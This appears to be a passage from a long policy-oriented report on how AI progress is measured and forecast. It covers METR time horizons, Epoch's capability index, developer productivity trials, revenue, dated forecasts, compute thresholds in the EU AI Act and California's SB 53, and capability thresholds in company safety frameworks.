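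Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with horizons estimated from OpenAI's internal data and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (updated 13 October). For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a forecast of rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long. The gap was also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark-based estimates or AI 2027 implied.

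### How much of the gap is real

Naam derived the benchmark figures from an index, not from METR's tests, and lists the choice of index among the objections to the comparison. The results depend heavily on how index scores are converted to horizons. When Naam used the best score on the index on 1 September, the horizon came out at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

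A simpler conversion gives a smaller gap. The best model on the index that day was Claude Fable 5, 12.5 points above GPT-5. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, METR's two estimates for GPT-5 imply a 50% horizon of 13 to 20 hours for Fable 5. Since 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long, its 80% horizon would be roughly 2.6 to 4 hours. That is still 13 to 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is a large gap but far less than 133 times.

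Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in whose time is measured. METR says its horizons are closer to what a newcomer can do than to the daily work of a professional who knows the project, and contractors working on METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a 12-minute task for them might take a newcomer between one hour and three and a half. That difference could explain most of the remaining gap, although OpenAI says only that it estimates the time "a human" would take.

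Naam also lists the objection that some requests are impossible, such as when a researcher asks an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist. If one request in ten were impossible, regardless of length, the October figures would give an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes on the possible requests, instead of 16. If one in five were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. Impossible requests could therefore explain a two- or threefold gap, but not a 33-fold one.

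Users also choose what to delegate, which can distort the figures in either direction. If people give agents only work they expect to be done well, agents will look better than they are. As the models improve, though, people will hand over harder work. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate more high-level and longer tasks, so success rates at a given length may understate how much the models have improved. Leaving out requests with unclear outcomes probably has the opposite effect, because it also removes much of the work that is hard to check.

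Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, though its public models don't suggest this. In September, Claude Fable 5 was only 1.5 index points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, about a third of a doubling. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable figures and used little of its data because it hasn't.

After these corrections, benchmark horizons probably still exceed the horizons of everyday research work at 80% reliability, by a factor that could be anywhere from small to more than a hundred. A forecaster estimating when research will be automated should not treat the headline horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI.

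### Timing developers with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids many of these problems by measuring how long real work takes. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on issues in projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or disallowed for each issue. They took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%.

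A later round pointed to a modest speed-up instead, but by then the method had started to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed them up. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is two hours out of ten. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI, the trial will find no saving.

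Many developers also run several agents at once. Three one-hour tasks take three hours in sequence, but a developer using agents might work on them in parallel and finish all three after 90 minutes. A timer on each task would show a 50% slowdown, although the three tasks together took half as long. METR is changing its study design and considering alternatives, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

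The units in which a trial reports its results also affect the shape of the trend. If better tools cut a one-hour task to 30 minutes, then 15, then 7.5, the time saved rises from 50% to 75% to 88% and appears to level off, while the speed-up rises from twofold to fourfold to eightfold and appears exponential.

### What revenue and productivity add

Revenue has some advantages over any benchmark. Customers pay for work that no program can check, and they stop paying if the results aren't worth the trouble. Revenue is also measured on a ratio scale, so its growth rate is meaningful. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew faster each year from 2024 to early 2026, which makes it hard to believe that benchmark gains had no practical value.

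Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and neither tracks capability closely. If a company sells the same model at the same price to twice as many customers each year, its revenue grows exponentially while capability doesn't grow. If competition cuts prices tenfold and customers use five times as much, revenue halves even though people are getting far more from the models.

Usage has a similar weakness, because people take time to change their habits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the company's default AI tool for months after the release of its coding agent, Codex. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at API prices, and in November Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported spending of up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure what companies put into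 the work. OpenAI cautions that counts of code and experiments are hard to interpret, partly because its computing power grew over the same period.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI may add to this slowdown if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

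Productivity can also grow faster each year even when AI takes over work at a steady rate. If AI takes over another fifth of a job's original tasks every year and does them instantly, while a person does the rest at the same speed as before, output per hour of the person's work rises to 1.25 times its starting level after one year, about 1.67 times after two, 2.5 times after three and 5 times after four.

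| Year | Share of the job AI does | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 5.0 |

Automation advances by the same amount every year, but output gains little at first and then doubles in the final year. If AI can't do the last fifth of the work, which might be deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough, output stops rising at five times its original level, however much the models improve at everything else. Narayanan expects people to keep doing this kind of work, which is essential but hard to write down as a task.

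## Which scales should forecasters and policymakers trust, and for what?

The scale a forecaster or policymaker needs depends on the question. To decide whether a model has passed a danger threshold, an official needs only a measure that ranks models correctly near that threshold. If the threshold is 60 and a model scores 62, the model is still above it when both numbers are squared or converted to logarithms. To predict when models will cross the threshold, a forecaster needs a scale on which past trends have continued. To say that progress is accelerating, a researcher needs an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress.

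| Question | What the scale must provide | Suitable measure | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a danger threshold? | correct order near the threshold | a test of the dangerous task, with a pass mark set in advance | evaluators don't get the model's best work out of it |
| How far behind is a rival? | correct order, plus release dates | Epoch's index, or one test that both models took | small errors in score become months of error |
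| When will models cross a threshold? | a trend that has predicted later results | the logarithm of the time horizon, or Epoch's index | the trend bends, or the threshold is in the wrong place |
| Is progress accelerating? | equal steps | several indices, each with a fixed set of tests | new tests change the size of a step |
| How many times cheaper or faster? | a true zero | price of a fixed score, time saved | a ratio of prices isn't a ratio of ability |
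| Can an employer hand over this job? | success rate at the required reliability | trials on the employer's own work | people choose which tasks enter the trial |
| Which future models need supervision? | a quantity known before training | training compute | better methods get more from the same compute |

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a line

METR used a simple scale like this in November, when its staff graded AI evaluations that models had designed. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", and that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Nobody can calculate a growth rate from those grades, but a manager doesn't need one to decide whether to use the designs.

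Noise can still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model succeeds on half of 20 dangerous tasks. A model whose true success rate is 45% will reach ten successes 41% of the time, and one whose true rate is 55% will fall short 25% of the time. With 200 tasks, the 45% model would succeed on half of them about 9% of the time. The extra tasks need to be close to the threshold in difficulty, because very easy and very hard tasks add little information.

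Safeguards also take time to prepare, so the warning threshold has to be set below the dangerous level. If preparation takes six months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon roughly triples in the meantime, so the company should act when it reaches about a third of the dangerous length. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the company could wait until it reaches a little over half that length.

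### Testing a scale

A scale has to meet a higher standard to answer questions about dates and rates. Forecasters can check several things before relying on one, including whether models still have room to score higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the model's horizon when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the suite, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, though 15 to 40 minutes is most likely. A saturated measure does less harm if its publisher says where it stops working, as METR does with its 16-hour warning.

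A scale's numbers gain meaning when they are tied to something outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, used in schools, which puts readers and books on one scale so that a pupil's score indicates which books they can follow. Time horizons are tied to human working time in the same way, so they depend on accurate timings. For 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead. Epoch's index has no built-in anchor, but it can be checked against outside evidence. Hong gave six models, including the two that top the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

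Forecasters should choose the transformation, starting date and list of models before seeing the results. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress without trend lines, then with public models only, then with Opus models only. Each version is defensible, and a researcher who tries them all can pick the one with the most convincing bend.

Forecasts need to be checked against data that wasn't used to fit the curve. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI calculated forecast errors for the next release and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, but it had decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the one that counted. It kept a competing curve under consideration if that curve beat the best one in at least 5% of the reruns that left out some of the data.

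Swapping the tasks is a harder test, and METR's swap was incomplete. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some old models were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that runs them. The early part of the trend therefore still depends on the old tasks. Companies could help at little expense by keeping retired models available to evaluators.

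The last check is whether the publisher reports cost. An official worried about hobbyists needs to know what a model can do for a few dollars a task, while one worried about foreign governments needs to know what it can do at any price. METR's headline time horizon provides only the second kind of information.

None of the measures passes every check. The time horizon is the most closely tied to a real-world quantity, but it has little room left to measure stronger models. Epoch's index has more room, but its tie to real-world quantities is weak. Training loss never saturates the way a benchmark does, but its published record is short and comes from the companies that train the models.

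### How trend forecasts have fared

Several people have published dated forecasts of time horizons, which others can now score. In 2025, most of the errors overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote in August that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 8-hour figure described a scenario, not Greenblatt's best guess, and a model did pass 8 hours six months later.

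The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included a curve that bent upwards even on a logarithmic axis. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the curve showed 4 hours for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, reached 42 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

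In 2026, forecasters began to underestimate progress. On 14 January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few more in case the recent speed-up was real. By 5 March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure one that long.

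The 40-hour horizon reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of December, so the March figure may turn out to be somewhat high. Cotra had raised the forecast fourfold partly because of one very noisy measurement and partly because agents had written a browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

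The forecast for horizons without written reasoning became outdated fastest. It used data up to April 2026, and its median projection was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 30 minutes in September 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated the same figure from maths problems alone.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Miss in doublings |
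|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| AI 2027's curve, end of 2025, 80% success | 4 hours | 42 minutes | 2.5 too high |
| Cotra in January, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours so far | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra in March, end of 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours so far | at least 1.3 too high so far |
| No written reasoning, by 2028 | 7 minutes | 15–40 minutes in 2026 | 1.1 to 2.5 too low |

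Forecast errors that look enormous in hours look smaller in months. At four months per doubling, AI 2027's curve was about ten months early, and Cotra's January forecast was about three months late.

The forecasts that held up best were short-term ones that extended a straight trend line. Thomas Kwa guessed in April 2025 that horizons on well-defined tasks would double every three to four months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November 2026. Epoch's trend of 14 index points a year predicted GPT-6 Astra's score almost exactly. This is a small sample, and people remember striking hits and misses better than ordinary ones. The evidence still favours extrapolating the recent slope on a logarithmic scale for six months or a year, with a margin of error of at least a factor of two.

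Forecasts also need to state their thresholds in hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, forecast that models would complete tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time from Opus 4.6's 12 hours only if a week means 168 clock hours. The same trend would reach a 40-hour working week in early 2027. A clock week is also nearly as long as METR's 167-hour working month, so forecasts that seem to disagree about weeks and months may refer to tasks of the same length.

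### Carrying the horizon out to years of work

Forecasts of automated AI research need time horizons far longer than METR can test. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

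To reach such dates, the project's original model related METR's measured horizons to effective compute and assumed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then calculated when effective compute would be high enough, allowing for the help that AI gives to research along the way. Moss's required horizon of 125 years comes from these forecasts.

The forecast relies on an assumed curve to get from the longest measured horizon to the required one. Going from 40 hours to 125 working years of 2,000 hours each takes 12.6 doublings. A simplified calculation that starts in September 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months and leaves out AI's help with research gives very different dates depending on the curve.

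| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 84 months | 2033 |
| equally long | 45 months | mid-2030 |
| 10% shorter | 27 months | late 2028 |
| 20% shorter | 17 months | early 2028 |

The required horizon affects the date much less. Doubling it from 125 to 250 years would move the date in the constant row by only 3.6 months. We can't yet tell from the data which row is right. In Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the exponential and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year one.

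The main reason to expect shorter doubling times is that people can split long projects into parts. Cotra reports a METR colleague's proposal to rate a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A year of routine coding that twelve people could finish in a month would count as a month, while a year-long proof that only one mathematician can work on at a time would still count as a year. This would remove some of the artificial length that the scale gives to projects that can be split, but evaluators would have to time whole teams, which costs far more than timing individuals.

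In November, the project based its forecasts on other evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. It concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure matches taking 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8, so the choice of scale changes the result only slightly.

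Their target was also more demanding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The methods gave these dates:

- February 2027, from the project's existing model, using only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026
- July or September 2027, from continuing the recent pace in a straight line on a scale of research taste, meaning skill at choosing which research to do
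- July or December 2027, from the growing boost to software research that each point on the capability index brings
- late 2027, from extending a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated
- mid-2028, from an exponential fitted to researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them

The earliest date deserves the least weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Keeping only the matching futures therefore discards almost everything that was likely under the model and relies on its most unusual assumptions. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. They all now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately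 slow down. That conclusion depends on METR's estimate for a single company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

### Why laws count compute

Legislators have mostly avoided these scales. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

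Training compute suits regulation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, so the law can impose duties on a model that nobody can test yet. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. Compute also has a true zero and no ceiling, and a company can't change the figure by choosing a flattering benchmark.

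The weakness of training compute as a measure is that the same amount produces a more capable model every year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, a model trained in 2027 with just under 10^25 operations would match a 2024 model trained with 27 times as much. The 2024 model would be above California's threshold, but the equally capable 2027 model would be below the EU's. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, which can raise its scores considerably.

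In the EU, a company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. A compute threshold works reasonably well for deciding which companies to inspect, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous.

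### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies' frameworks set out what safeguards a company will add when its models reach a given capability. Most of the thresholds describe one ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, so checking them requires only a scale that orders models correctly near that level. Thresholds for automated AI research demand more of a scale because some companies define them by the pace of progress. For example, one way to meet the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is for a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, over a sustained period.

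*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the equivalent threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly caused the speed-up. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to that report or see the unredacted version.

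A claim that AI progress is "twice as fast" means little without a scale. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the minutes it gains per month also double every few months, so progress measured in minutes would become "twice as fast" several times a year with no change in the trend. On a logarithmic scale, a drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a 1.9-fold speed-up. OpenAI's training loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, while its models' scores on Epoch's index rose at their usual pace.

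A threshold needs to specify the scale and also which part of an estimate's interval it applies to. METR's estimate for Anthropic's internal index was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has clearly crossed the threshold if it applies to the upper end, but not if it applies to the lower end, and the central estimate falls just short. The policy's other condition also leaves unclear whether AI must account for the whole doubling. If it must, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would not be enough.

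Companies could close these gaps by fixing the index, the baseline dates and the decision rule in advance. If recognising a crossing too late is more dangerous than recognising it too early, it makes sense to use the upper end of the interval as the trigger. Outsiders would also need the data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Naam says a company that expects its pace of progress to double is irresponsible if it withholds the most compelling evidence, and wants AI companies to compete to publish such data.

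### One public chart or a set of indicators

International reports rely on the time-horizon chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition describes AI agents that reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is consistent with METR's 80% horizons for late 2025, which are more cautious than the 50% figures in most headlines. The edition also finds that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' ability to track them.

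According to the explainer, a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably choose METR's horizon chart. Its slope is more reliable than any single point on it, and software skill matters beyond software because much of AI research is writing code. A single chart can also change public debate. Nguyen and Fithian quote a comparison of the chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped orient climate policy, and say that the horizon chart helped build support for slowing AI development before the idea reached the front pages in summer 2026.

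METR's chart also has limits that carbon dioxide measurements don't. Any well-equipped laboratory can measure carbon dioxide concentration, and the instrument keeps working at high values. METR added its last model to the old chart in May 2026 and published its next results in November. METR had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A chart of software tasks also can't show whether models have become dangerous in biology or persuasion.

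A set of specific indicators could cover those risks, along with price, reliability and companies' success rates on their own work. But more indicators produce more false alarms. If each of twelve indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any year is 46%. A long list also lets advocates on every side cite the indicator that suits them.

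Governments need only one chart, on a logarithmic axis with its reliable range marked, to show the public and busy ministers how fast AI is advancing. They should base legal duties and emergency plans on separate tests of specific dangers, with pass marks that officials set before the results come in.
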